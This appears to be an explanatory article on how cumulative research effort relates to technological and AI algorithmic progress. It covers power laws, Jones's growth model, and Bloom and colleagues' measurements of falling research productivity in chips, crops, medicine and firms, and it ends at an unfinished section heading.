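# Cumulative research effort and algorithmic progress: the log-log relationship and the debate over whether ideas are getting harder to find

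## What a straight line between research effort and progress means

People who study technological progress often compare how much research a field has done so far with how far its technology has advanced. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies a quantity by the same factor, the points for many technologies lie close to a straight line. The slope of that line shows how much progress goes with a given proportional increase in total research. Doubling all the research ever done may go with a product that is twice as good in one field but only 25% better in another.

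Economists came to this relation while trying to explain why growth has stayed roughly steady even though industries and whole countries have multiplied their research workforces. Computer chips are the standard case. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling because rising research effort made up for falling output per researcher.

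AI forecasters use the same line to ask what would happen if AI systems could do research, since effort could then grow much faster than any human profession has. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI does all the work of AI research, efficiency gains at the present pace would alone enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. How much progress such a workforce would make depends on the slope of the line and on whether the line continues beyond the range observed so far.

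### Measuring effort and progress

Research effort, written *I*, is research input per unit of time. The simplest measure is a count of researchers. Spending also works, but only when divided by the price of what it buys, since a budget that doubles while researchers' wages double pays for no extra research. AI companies buy compute (the amount of computation available or used, whether for training, experiments or running models) as well as labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the growth of an index of input prices from the growth of all research spending. If a laboratory spends four times as much as last year and its inputs cost a third more on average, its research effort has tripled. Nobody has a ready-made price index for AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not.

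The slope depends on what is counted as effort. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because they want to know what would happen if the stock of compute stayed about constant. They note that this gives a lower return than counting every input would.

Cumulative research effort is all the effort a field has put into research up to a given date. A hundred researchers working for ten years add 1,000 researcher-years to it. When yearly effort grows at a steady rate for a long time, the total grows at that rate too. At 5 per cent a year, for example, the total settles at about twenty times the current year's effort. Under steady growth, the slope is therefore about the same whether one uses yearly or cumulative effort. But if a field suddenly doubles its staff, its yearly effort doubles at once while its cumulative effort barely changes at first.

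Progress is harder to measure. The usual measure for AI software is algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, which doubles when a program needs half as much computing to reach the same level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to match GPT-2's error in predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* doubled about every nine months. Other estimates vary widely, with error bars that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year in a survey published in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates. The survey's author prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

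To measure innovation across a whole economy, economists use total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when a country produces more from the same workers and machines, and better technology is one reason that happens. Whether it is a good enough proxy is disputed. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that nobody should ever use it to measure innovation. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of statistical methods, reports that a standard test could not rule out that the chosen measure of research input had no influence on total factor productivity. The same kind of analysis did find a link in computer chess, but the survey calls this weak evidence of influence because the analysis could not correct for other causes.

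In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output that a one per cent change in an input causes while the other inputs stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this equals the local slope of a curve on logarithmic axes. However, the slope of a line fitted to historical data is an elasticity of progress with respect to effort only if the effort caused the progress.

### Three kinds of straight line

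Graphs of technological progress often show straight lines, and what a line means depends on which axes are logarithmic.

| Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Meaning of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, ordinary scale | Technology, log scale | Exponential growth |
| Cumulative effort, log scale | Technology, log scale | Power law |
| Effort or resources, log scale | Performance, ordinary scale | Logarithmic returns |

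Exponential growth means that technology multiplies by the same factor every year, which gives a straight line when technology is plotted on a logarithmic scale against time. Slower growth bends downward on this graph and faster growth bends upward. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The graph doesn't show research effort, so a straight line is compatible with a research workforce that never changes and with one that doubles every few years.

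A power law is the relation with which the debate over research effort is mostly concerned. If *S* is cumulative research effort and *k* is a constant, then

A = k × S^r

and, after taking logarithms of both sides,

log A = log k + r × log S.

This is the equation of a straight line with slope *r*, the returns to research effort. By the Epoch AI post's definition, doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so *r* is 1 if efficiency also doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

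Logarithmic returns are much worse than power-law returns, because multiplying the input by a given factor only ever adds the same fixed amount to the output. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart on which the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics contest for high-school students rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that such a line shows severe diminishing returns, since equal steps in accuracy take exponentially more compute. Suppose each additional 10 points on a test requires ten times the input. Going from 10 points to 20 then takes ten times as much, from 20 to 40 a hundred times, and from 40 to 80 ten thousand times. Under a power law, each of those doublings would multiply the input by the same factor.

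Whether progress follows a logarithm or a power law can depend on the unit used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of that score, which turns the same data into a power law with an exponent of about 6.5. Both descriptions are valid, but an exponent means little without the unit of progress. Algorithmic efficiency has the advantage of a natural unit, the amount of computing saved.

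If technology and effort each grow at a steady percentage rate, a graph of one against the other on two log axes must be a straight line, with a slope equal to the ratio of the growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues use this ratio to estimate the return to AI research. They take both efficiency and effort to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1. But two quantities that each grow at a steady rate will make a straight line even if they are unrelated. For example, a country's stock of recorded songs would make a straight line against algorithmic efficiency if both grew steadily.

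### What the slope implies

Suppose a field has spent 1,000 researcher-years and wants to improve its technology tenfold. With a slope of 1/3, it needs a thousand times as much cumulative effort, or a million researcher-years. With a slope of 1, it needs 10,000 researcher-years, and with a slope of 1.2, it needs about 6,800. A slope of 1.2 is the bottom of the range of central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three subfields of AI research.

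| Slope (r) | Effort multiplier for a doubling of A | For a tenfold gain | For a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 46 |

All three cases look equally smooth on log-log axes, and in all three the work gets harder. In the middle row, the first tenfold gain takes 9,000 additional researcher-years and the next takes 90,000. Even with a slope of 1.2, the second tenfold gain takes nearly seven times as much effort as the first. If difficulty were not rising, every doubling would take the same number of researcher-years, and the graph would curve upward more and more steeply. A straight line means that each doubling takes more researcher-years than the last by a constant factor, so it is not evidence that ideas are as easy to find as they used to be.

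When the slope is above 1, efficiency grows by a larger factor than cumulative effort. With a slope of 1.2, for example, doubling cumulative effort raises efficiency about 2.3-fold. But each further doubling of efficiency still takes about 1.8 times as much effort as the one before. Whether this counts as increasing or diminishing returns depends on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms, and writers who don't say which they mean cause a good deal of confusion.

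The slope determines how long each doubling takes when the workforce is constant. If the field reached its 1,000 researcher-years with 100 people over ten years and stays at that size, a slope of 1 means that its technology doubles after ten more years, and again 20 years after that. With a slope of 1/3, the next doubling takes 70 years and the following one 560. Evenly spaced doublings require effort to grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the growth rate of the technology divided by the slope. At a slope of 1/3, technology that improves by 2 per cent a year needs effort that grows by 6 per cent a year. This is one way a rapidly growing workforce can coincide with steady progress.

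*From Grind to Grasp* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might improve their successors, points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while further improvements require more work. The pace also depends on how much work a field can do in a year and how much earlier work it can reuse. If effort grows fast enough, it more than offsets the rising difficulty.

### Why a neural scaling law is a different relation

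Neural scaling laws also appear as straight lines on log-log axes, and people easily mistake them for the relation between research effort and progress. They relate a model's error to the amount of compute or data used to train it, or to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). OpenAI researchers published the best-known examples in 2020. Along each line, the training method stays the same and only the scale changes, so the improvement doesn't require new ideas.

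The slopes are very shallow. Forethought calculates that on OpenAI's graph for compute, cutting the error from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much computing. The exponent is 0.05, so halving the error means doubling the compute twenty times. The lines look steeper in the printed graphs because the axes have different ranges, chosen so that each line runs from corner to corner. The true slope has to be worked out from the numbers on the axes. The later Chinchilla study, which revised the balance between model size and data, did not find even a power law for compute. Its curve bends on log-log axes, so that reducing the error takes still more compute than a straight line would imply.

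The vertical axis can also show measures other than error. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares training compute with a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the relationship is close to a straight line on log-log axes. This is again a relationship between compute and performance, and it does not include research effort.

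On a graph of capability against training compute, a laboratory moves along the curve when it trains a larger model with its existing methods. Research effort goes into finding better methods, which shift the whole curve to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute. The size of that shift is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Forethought, using earlier figures from Epoch AI, estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together they multiply "effective compute" about twelvefold each year, and algorithms account for about 40 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

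The data don't fit this division neatly. Forethought assumed that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor without changing the slope of the scaling curve, but the Epoch AI post describes experiments in which this assumption fails. Researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 arithmetic operations of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. It changes the slope of the curve as well as shifting it, so its advantage grows as laboratories build larger models, even if their researchers discover nothing more. None of the experiments used more than 10^18 operations, so the claim that the same pattern holds at the frontier relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

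If it does hold there, forecasters are attributing to research effort some progress that came from compute growth, and their line is too steep. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias existing estimates of *r* upward, and that returns would be lower when compute grew slowly or not at all.

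## The growth model that predicts the line

A slope fitted to past data is useful for forecasting only if the process that produced it continues. Growth economists have an equation that produces a straight line under certain conditions and shows when the line should bend or change slope. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to correct Paul Romer's 1990 model. Both men wanted to explain the growth of whole economies, but researchers have since applied the equation to computer hardware, farming, medicine and software.

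### Romer's model and Jones's objection

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) explains growth as the result of deliberate research, much of it by firms seeking profit. The model relies on designs being "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use a design at the same time once somebody has worked it out. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and builds a factory with 100 workers to make it. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output of storage with no new design work. If the firm had also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make three times the original amount of storage from only twice as much of each input.

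Designs also make later research easier. An engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer of a century ago, because today's engineer can draw on everything that people discovered in between. Romer therefore made the output of new designs proportional both to the skilled labour in research and to the number of existing designs. With *I* for research effort, *A* for the level of technology and θ (theta) for a constant,

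new technology per year = θ × I × A

and, after dividing both sides by A,

growth rate of A = θ × I.

Constant research effort produces a constant growth rate. If a thousand researchers improve technology by 2 per cent this year, the same thousand will improve it by 2 per cent every following year. Percentage gains never become harder, so the log-log graph curves upward instead of approaching a straight line.

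Romer wrote that unbounded growth, which depends on the last *A* in his equation, is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the proportional form because it was convenient and because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. He thought that whether they would eventually shrink was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not settle.

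Because of the *I*, the model predicts that twice as many researchers should produce twice the growth rate, which economists call a scale effect. Romer kept the population and its skills fixed, largely to simplify the mathematics, so his analysis did not cover a growing research workforce. But the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States has grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. An economy that grew at 2 per cent with the original workforce should now be growing at more than 10 per cent, and nothing like that has happened. Part of the increase in researchers came from a shift of workers into research. Jones (2002) reports that researchers' share of the American workforce tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three-quarters of one per cent.

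Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, concluded that the scale effect was inconsistent with the record of the industrialised countries. In another 1995 article, Jones used similar reasoning against models in which the investment rate determines growth. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in machinery and other durable equipment rose from just over 4 per cent of GDP to more than 7 per cent in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, while growth rates, if anything, fell.

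This kind of argument can fail if some other change offset the rise in the supposed cause. Jones looked for such a change in the case of investment and found no plausible one, since education and openness to trade had also risen. For research, an obvious candidate is that further progress may have become harder, and Jones built that possibility into his revised model.

The scale effect matches the evidence better over very long periods. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, acknowledges Michael Kremer's finding that the prediction fits evidence from one million BC to the twentieth century. However, Kremer also showed that the same evidence fits Jones's own model, so it can't be used to choose between the two.

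### Jones's law of motion

An equation for how fast something changes is a law of motion. In the form that *Estimating Idea Production* uses, Jones's law is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here θ sets the overall pace, and its value depends on the units. Counting researchers in thousands instead of individually changes θ but not the rest of the equation.

The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder each proportional gain becomes as technology improves. When β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve, and when β is 3, it cuts the rate to an eighth. Romer's model is the special case in which β is zero.

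The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much a rise in effort speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. Values below 1 make sense when researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work, as firms in a patent race may do by running parallel projects that lead to the same invention. *Estimating Idea Production* cites Sequeira and Neves's pooled analysis of earlier estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

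The two exponents are easy to confuse because both can make research look less productive. When λ is low, a field gets little from hiring more people today, but the crowding disappears when the extra people leave. A high β makes research harder as the field progresses, and that difficulty persists however many people work there.

Many papers describe the absolute amount of new technology instead of the growth rate. Multiplying both sides of the law by A gives

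new technology per year = θ × A^φ × I^λ, where φ = 1 − β.

When φ (phi) is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers add more in absolute terms, but each percentage gain can still become harder. Suppose φ and β are both 0.5, and a workforce adds 10 units a year when technology stands at 100. When technology reaches 400, the same workforce adds 20 units a year, but the growth rate has fallen from 10 per cent to 5. When φ is zero, constant effort adds the same absolute amount each year, and when φ is negative, it adds less each year.

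The letters vary between papers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) adds research capital, such as computers and laboratory equipment, as a separate input, and uses β for its exponent and θ for the exponent on technology.

| Source | New technology per year, in the source's letters | Equivalent of β in Jones's law |
|---|---|---|
| Romer | δ × H × A | 0 |
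| Jones | δ × L × A^φ | 1 − φ |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | B × K^β × L^γ × A^θ | 1 − θ |

*H* and *L* stand for researchers, *K* for research capital, and δ and *B* for constants.

### From the law of motion to a straight line

The law gives the speed of progress at one moment. Calculating how far a field gets over many years requires adding up its progress, which is awkward because the difficulty keeps changing. Changing the variable from A to A^β removes this problem.

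A small change in A changes A^β by β × A^(β−1) times as much. So one takes the equation for new technology per year, which is θ × A^(1−β) × I^λ, and multiplies it by β × A^(β−1). The powers of A cancel:

yearly change in A^β = β × θ × I^λ.

The right-hand side contains only effort, so a thousand researchers add the same amount to A^β whether the field is young or old. The rising difficulty is now in the conversion from A^β back to A. If β is 3, doubling A requires an eightfold increase in A^β.

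Adding up the years from a starting date, at which technology stood at A0, gives

A^β = A0^β + β × θ × (the sum over time of I^λ).

If λ is 1, the sum is simply cumulative research effort, *S*. Once the starting term A0^β is small compared with the rest, one can drop it, which leaves

A = (β × θ × S)^(1/β).

This is a power law, so its log-log graph is a straight line with slope 1/β. The constant θ moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

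The early part of the line bends because the starting term is not yet small. A field has usually made some progress before anyone starts counting its researchers. The effort it would have taken to reach that starting level under the same law is S0 = A0^β / (β × θ). If S is the effort counted since then, the slope at any point is 1/β multiplied by S / (S0 + S). For example, if β is 3 and the field inherited the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years, the slope is 1/6 after another 1,000 researcher-years and 0.3 after 9,000, and it approaches 1/3 as effort accumulates.

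| Researcher-years since counting began | Technology relative to the start | Slope at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 2.22 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 4.66 | 0.33 |

β is 3 throughout, and the graph steepens only because the count leaves out earlier research. Somebody who saw only the first two rows might wrongly conclude that returns to research were improving quickly. The slope reaches 90% of its final value once the field has done nine times as much research as it inherited.

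An earlier starting date makes the bend smaller, but it is hard to know how early the date must be. *Estimating Idea Production* recommends a reference date at which A^β was much lower than it later became. Choosing such a date requires some idea of β, which is usually what the researcher is trying to estimate. Few fields have plausibly followed the same law, with the same exponents, since their technology was near zero. A researcher who treats S0 as adjustable can also straighten many curves that are unrelated to the law.

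### How the path of effort changes the slope

When λ is below 1, the slope also depends on how a field accumulated its effort. If the workforce stays the same size, cumulative effort and A^β each grow by a fixed amount every year, so they rise in proportion and the slope settles at 1/β. In this case λ doesn't affect the slope, because the degree of crowding never changes.

If effort grows at a steady percentage rate, cumulative effort S eventually stays in proportion to the current year's effort I. The sum of I^λ is then proportional to the current year's I^λ, and therefore to S^λ. So A^β grows in proportion to S^λ, and the slope is λ/β, which is *r*, the returns to research effort. This is lower than 1/β because each doubling of cumulative effort now comes with a doubling of the number of people working at the same time, who get in one another's way.

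The two slopes agree only if λ is 1. A workforce that starts small and grows by the same number of people each year gives a slope halfway between them.

| Path of research effort | Slope against cumulative effort | Slope if λ = 0.5 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/β | 1 |
| Grows by the same number of people each year | (1 + λ) / (2β) | 0.75 |
| Grows by the same percentage each year | λ/β | 0.5 |

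A straight line fitted to a period of steady growth can therefore give wrong predictions when the pattern of effort changes. Using the exponents in the last column, suppose that effort has grown steadily for a long time, then jumps tenfold overnight and stays constant. Just after the jump, the slope drops from 0.5 to about 0.16, because ten times as many people are now crowding one another. It then climbs, passes 0.5 when cumulative effort has grown about fivefold, and approaches 1. By the time cumulative effort has grown tenfold, technology has improved 2.4-fold under the law, compared with 3.2-fold if the old line is extended. The old line overpredicts technology until cumulative effort has grown about 28-fold, and underpredicts it after that.

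If λ were known, one could avoid this problem by plotting technology against the sum of I^λ, which gives a slope of 1/β on every path once the starting term is small. But λ can't be identified from steady growth alone. Under steady growth, λ = 1 and β = 3 produce the same line as λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, since *r* is one-third in both cases. With constant effort, the first pair gives a slope of one-third and the second two-thirds. Only periods in which effort speeds up, slows down or jumps can distinguish the two pairs. *Estimating Idea Production* calculates that, even without random noise, identifying θ, β and λ requires at least four observations of technology.

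### Balanced growth

Balanced growth is a path on which effort and technology each grow at a constant percentage rate. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the fall in A^(−β) must exactly offset the rise in I^λ. That requires

β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of I,

or

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of I.

With λ = 1 and β = 3, if effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 1.33 per cent a year. A field with a higher θ has better technology at any date, but it doesn't grow faster in the long run, because the constant θ drops out of the growth rate.

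The same applies to the size of the workforce. Suppose the workforce in this example suddenly doubles and then continues to grow at 4 per cent. The growth rate of technology jumps from 1.33 to 2.67 per cent. But faster progress also makes further gains harder sooner, so growth falls to 1.78 per cent after 17 years and 1.52 per cent after 35. Growth eventually returns to 1.33 per cent, but technology remains 26 per cent better than it would have been without the extra researchers, because 2 raised to the power of one-third is about 1.26. *r* is therefore also the long-run percentage gain in the level of technology from a permanent one per cent increase in effort.

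The speed of this return follows from the law of motion. If *g* is the growth rate of technology, then *g* itself changes at a percentage rate of

λ × growth rate of I − β × g.

On the balanced path the two terms cancel. If *g* departs from its balanced value, it moves back, because the second term is larger when *g* is too high and smaller when *g* is too low. Close to the balanced path, the gap between *g* and that value shrinks each year by λ times the growth rate of effort, or by 4 per cent in the example. A small gap therefore halves in about 17 years (0.693 divided by 0.04). The exponent β determines the growth rate on the balanced path but does not affect the speed of this adjustment.

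This matters for anyone who estimates *r* by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort. In an economy whose research effort grows at 4 per cent a year, a single disturbance can distort that ratio for decades. The distortion fades much sooner in a fast-growing field. If effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for AI research, a small deviation halves in less than eight months when λ is 1, and in about 15 months when λ is 0.5. The ratio can still be distorted if the growth rate of effort keeps changing. Errors in measuring effort and progress are a separate problem.

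For whole economies, the formula ties long-run growth to population. The share of people who do research can't rise forever, so research effort can eventually grow only as fast as the population. In Jones's 1998 version of the model, where λ is 1, technology grows at the rate of population growth divided by 1 − φ. A research subsidy raises the level of income but does not change the long-run growth rate. Income per person is also a power of population size, so it follows the same log-log line with people in place of researchers. If the population stops growing, technology continues to improve without limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

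Several economists disliked these conclusions and looked for another way to remove the scale effect. In their models, the number of products rises with the population, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Growth per product can then stay constant even if φ is 1, as it is in Romer's model. Jones pointed out that this only works if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. If it rises more slowly, the scale effect comes back, and if it rises faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth. His own model is less fragile because it only requires φ to be below 1, but he acknowledged that only empirical work can show which model describes the world.

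Research also uses equipment, and unlike population, equipment grows as technology improves. In the model of Besiroglu and colleagues, new ideas raise output, and part of that output becomes new research capital. They illustrate the model with an exponent of 0.4 on researchers and the equivalent of a β of 0.5. Without research capital, technology then grows by 0.8 per cent for each per cent of population growth. Adding capital with an exponent of only 0.1 raises that to 1.25 per cent. A graph of technology against the number of researchers would then have a slope of 1.25, although λ/β for researchers is still 0.8, because the slope also includes the effect of equipment, which the graph leaves out.

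Balanced growth may also explain why progress often splits about evenly between greater use of resources and more efficient use of them, a pattern Erdil observes in *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*. In computer chess, the 2016-era program Stockfish 8 would have reached a rating of about 3,000 on 1997 hardware, about 500 points above the 2,500 of that era's software. On 2015 hardware it reached about 3,400, so better hardware added about 400 points. If a field divides its budget so that an extra dollar does equal good wherever it is spent, spending on each factor ends up growing at the same rate, and each factor grows in proportion to its own *r*. An even split would then mean that the factors have similar returns. Erdil calls this explanation speculative, and it fails where outsiders pay for one of the factors, as in chess, where programmers did not finance the worldwide improvement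 in computer chips.

### Choosing a measure of progress

Under Jones's law, exponential growth in research effort leads to steady exponential growth in A. A measure of progress that behaves differently under those conditions can't be A, though some transformation of it might be. *Estimating Idea Production* therefore recommends using whichever of a series X, its logarithm or its exponential one would expect to grow exponentially, at least eventually, if research effort did.

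Chess ratings show why the choice of A matters. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year while the effort behind it grows by a constant percentage. The annual gain shrinks as a percentage of the rating, from 2.5 per cent at 2,000 points to 1.7 per cent at 3,000. If A were the rating, the field would appear to be drifting away from balanced growth, and its apparent *r* would decline towards zero. The exponential of the rating grows at a constant percentage rate and so fits the law. Choosing between the two measures means making an assumption about what counts as a proportional improvement.

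For software, the usual solution is to convert performance into computing power. Epoch AI's researchers did this for Stockfish in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* They took the rating gain from each update and estimated by what factor computation would have had to increase for the old program to achieve the same gain. That factor is the program's gain in algorithmic efficiency. Total factor productivity is also a multiplier, but that alone does not show that it should grow exponentially, and some economists argue that it grows by constant amounts instead.

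Even when a measure fits the law, its powers fit equally well. If A obeys the law with returns *r*, then A² obeys it with returns 2*r*. For example, if engineers halve the width and length of a transistor, they double the number of transistors along each edge of a chip and quadruple the number on its surface. Measuring progress by transistors per square millimetre therefore gives an *r* twice as high as measuring it by transistors per millimetre, from the same research and chips.

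Whether *r* is above or below 1 therefore has no special significance until one specifies what A measures. The threshold matters when the technology supplies its own research effort, as when AI systems do AI research. In that case, A has to measure how much research the systems can do with a given amount of computation. Epoch AI cautions that several of the available series measure something else, such as the computation or data needed to train a system.

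## How falling research productivity was measured

Calculating a definite slope from Jones's law requires an estimate of β, the exponent that determines how quickly proportional gains become harder. The best-known estimates come from a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, which compared growth with research effort in the whole United States economy, several narrow fields and individual companies. In almost every case, research effort had multiplied while growth had stayed level or slowed.

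### Effective researchers

Bloom and colleagues start from an identity:

growth rate of A = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

Research productivity is growth divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 2 per cent a year, and 2,000 researchers later achieve the same growth, research productivity has halved. This relationship holds by definition, whatever causes growth, but data can refute the hypothesis that research productivity is constant, which Romer's model implies. In Jones's law with λ equal to 1, research productivity is θ × A^(−β), which falls as technology improves if β is above zero.

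Companies and governments usually report how much they spend on research, including equipment and materials. Bloom and colleagues convert all of this spending into "effective" researchers by dividing it by the average income of men with a university degree. Dividing by an ordinary price index would make a research staff of constant size seem to grow, because better technology makes wages rise faster than prices. Research productivity would then seem to fall even if it were constant, as Romer assumed.

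Dividing by wages also gives less weight to people who earn less. If laboratories run out of talented candidates and hire weaker ones at lower salaries, measured effort rises by less than the headcount. But the wage used is the average graduate's income, and the average graduate may become less able as more people go to university. The series would then understate how fast pay rose for equally able researchers, and so exaggerate both the growth of effort and the fall in research productivity. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, therefore repeat their calculations with a wage that grows one percentage point a year faster. This reduces the estimated decline in research productivity for the American economy from 5.1 to 4.1 per cent a year.

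### The American economy

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity for both the whole economy and single products, because either measure can mislead on its own. If the number of products grows with the population, as Jones's critics proposed, figures for the whole economy can hide steady progress on each product. Figures for single products can hide progress across the economy, since work on the steam engine may run into diminishing returns while inventors move on to electric power and the semiconductor.

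For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity as the growth of total factor productivity in each decade divided by research effort. It measures effort as investment in "intellectual property products" divided by wages. This category of the national accounts is mostly research and development, but also includes software, music, books and films. Between the 1930s and the early 21st century, effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 per cent a year, and research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1 per cent a year. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and the remaining factor of 1.8 comes from slower growth in total factor productivity.

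Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when growth recovered, but by the 2000s it was an eighth of its 1960s level. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

American companies also use discoveries made abroad, so American research alone is arguably too narrow a measure of research input. The appendix shows that the number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew 3.4-fold after 1981. With China and Russia included, the number grew 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. According to Bloom and colleagues, using these broader measures would make the decline in research productivity about the same size or larger.

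### Moore's law from spending to research productivity

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This is a continuous growth rate of about 35 per cent a year (the natural log of 2, 0.693, divided by 2). Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, so the change they measure in research productivity depends only on the change in research effort.

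They collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 semiconductor equipment makers. Many of these companies also do unrelated research, so the economists used patents to estimate how much of each budget went into chips. If a conglomerate spends $1 billion on research and a fifth of its patents are for semiconductors, $200 million counts as chip research. They then added up the budgets and divided the total by graduates' income.

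| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in transistors per chip | 35% | 35% |
| Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Growth per unit of effort | 35% | 1.9% |

Research productivity in chip development fell 18-fold in 43 years. Bloom and colleagues put the annual decline at 6.8 per cent, which halves productivity about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, the 18-fold increase in researchers would have made chips improve 18 times as fast.

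Every version of the calculation shows a large decline, but its size depends heavily on how each company's research is counted, so none of the estimates is precise. When Bloom and colleagues weight every company's budget by its share of semiconductor patents, including the budgets of specialists such as Intel, the fall is only 8-fold. It is 26-fold when they count the specialists' budgets in full but give less weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips. Their January 2017 draft reported that research effort had risen more than 75-fold. For Intel alone the fall is 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the growth of one company, which accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

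### Crops, medicine and companies

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the economists measured progress by the harvest per acre planted. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year. The economists measured effort by public and private research spending. Their narrow measure includes only research on breeding and genetic modification, and their broad measure adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

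| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in effort, narrow | Fall in research productivity, narrow | Rise in effort, broad | Fall in research productivity, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 52-fold | 5.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | none (rose 1.3% a year) |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 12-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |

For corn, research productivity fell by a larger factor than effort rose because yields also grew more slowly. Cotton yields grew faster towards the end of the period, which offset much of the rise in effort under the narrow measure and all of it under the broad one.

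In medicine, the simplest measure of progress is the number of new drugs the FDA approves each year. This number showed little trend after 1970, while drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was down fivefold overall.

A count of drugs does not show how useful they are, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved as fewer people died of cancer and heart disease. They multiplied a disease's share of deaths by the years of life lost per death and by the percentage fall in mortality. If a disease causes 20 per cent of deaths, each death means ten lost years of life and mortality falls by 5 per cent, the average person gains 0.1 years. They measured research effort by counting scientific publications about the disease, or only those about clinical trials.

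Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards. In 1985, each publication of a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. From 1975 to 2006, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 if effort is measured by all cancer publications, and by a factor of 4.8 if it is measured by only trial publications. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields, ideas may become easier to find before they become harder.

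Case studies may not be typical, so the economists also examined listed American companies. They compared each company's research with its growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per employee, averaged over a decade. Among 469 companies they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12 per cent of these companies and stayed roughly constant at only 4 per cent.

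Bloom and colleagues selected these companies from more than 15,000, leaving out any decade in which a company shrank, reasoning that innovation doesn't cause decline. As a check, they kept the shrinking companies and treated all growth below 1 per cent as 1 per cent. This doubled the sample to 986 companies, and research productivity still fell 7.9-fold.

### From the decline to returns on research

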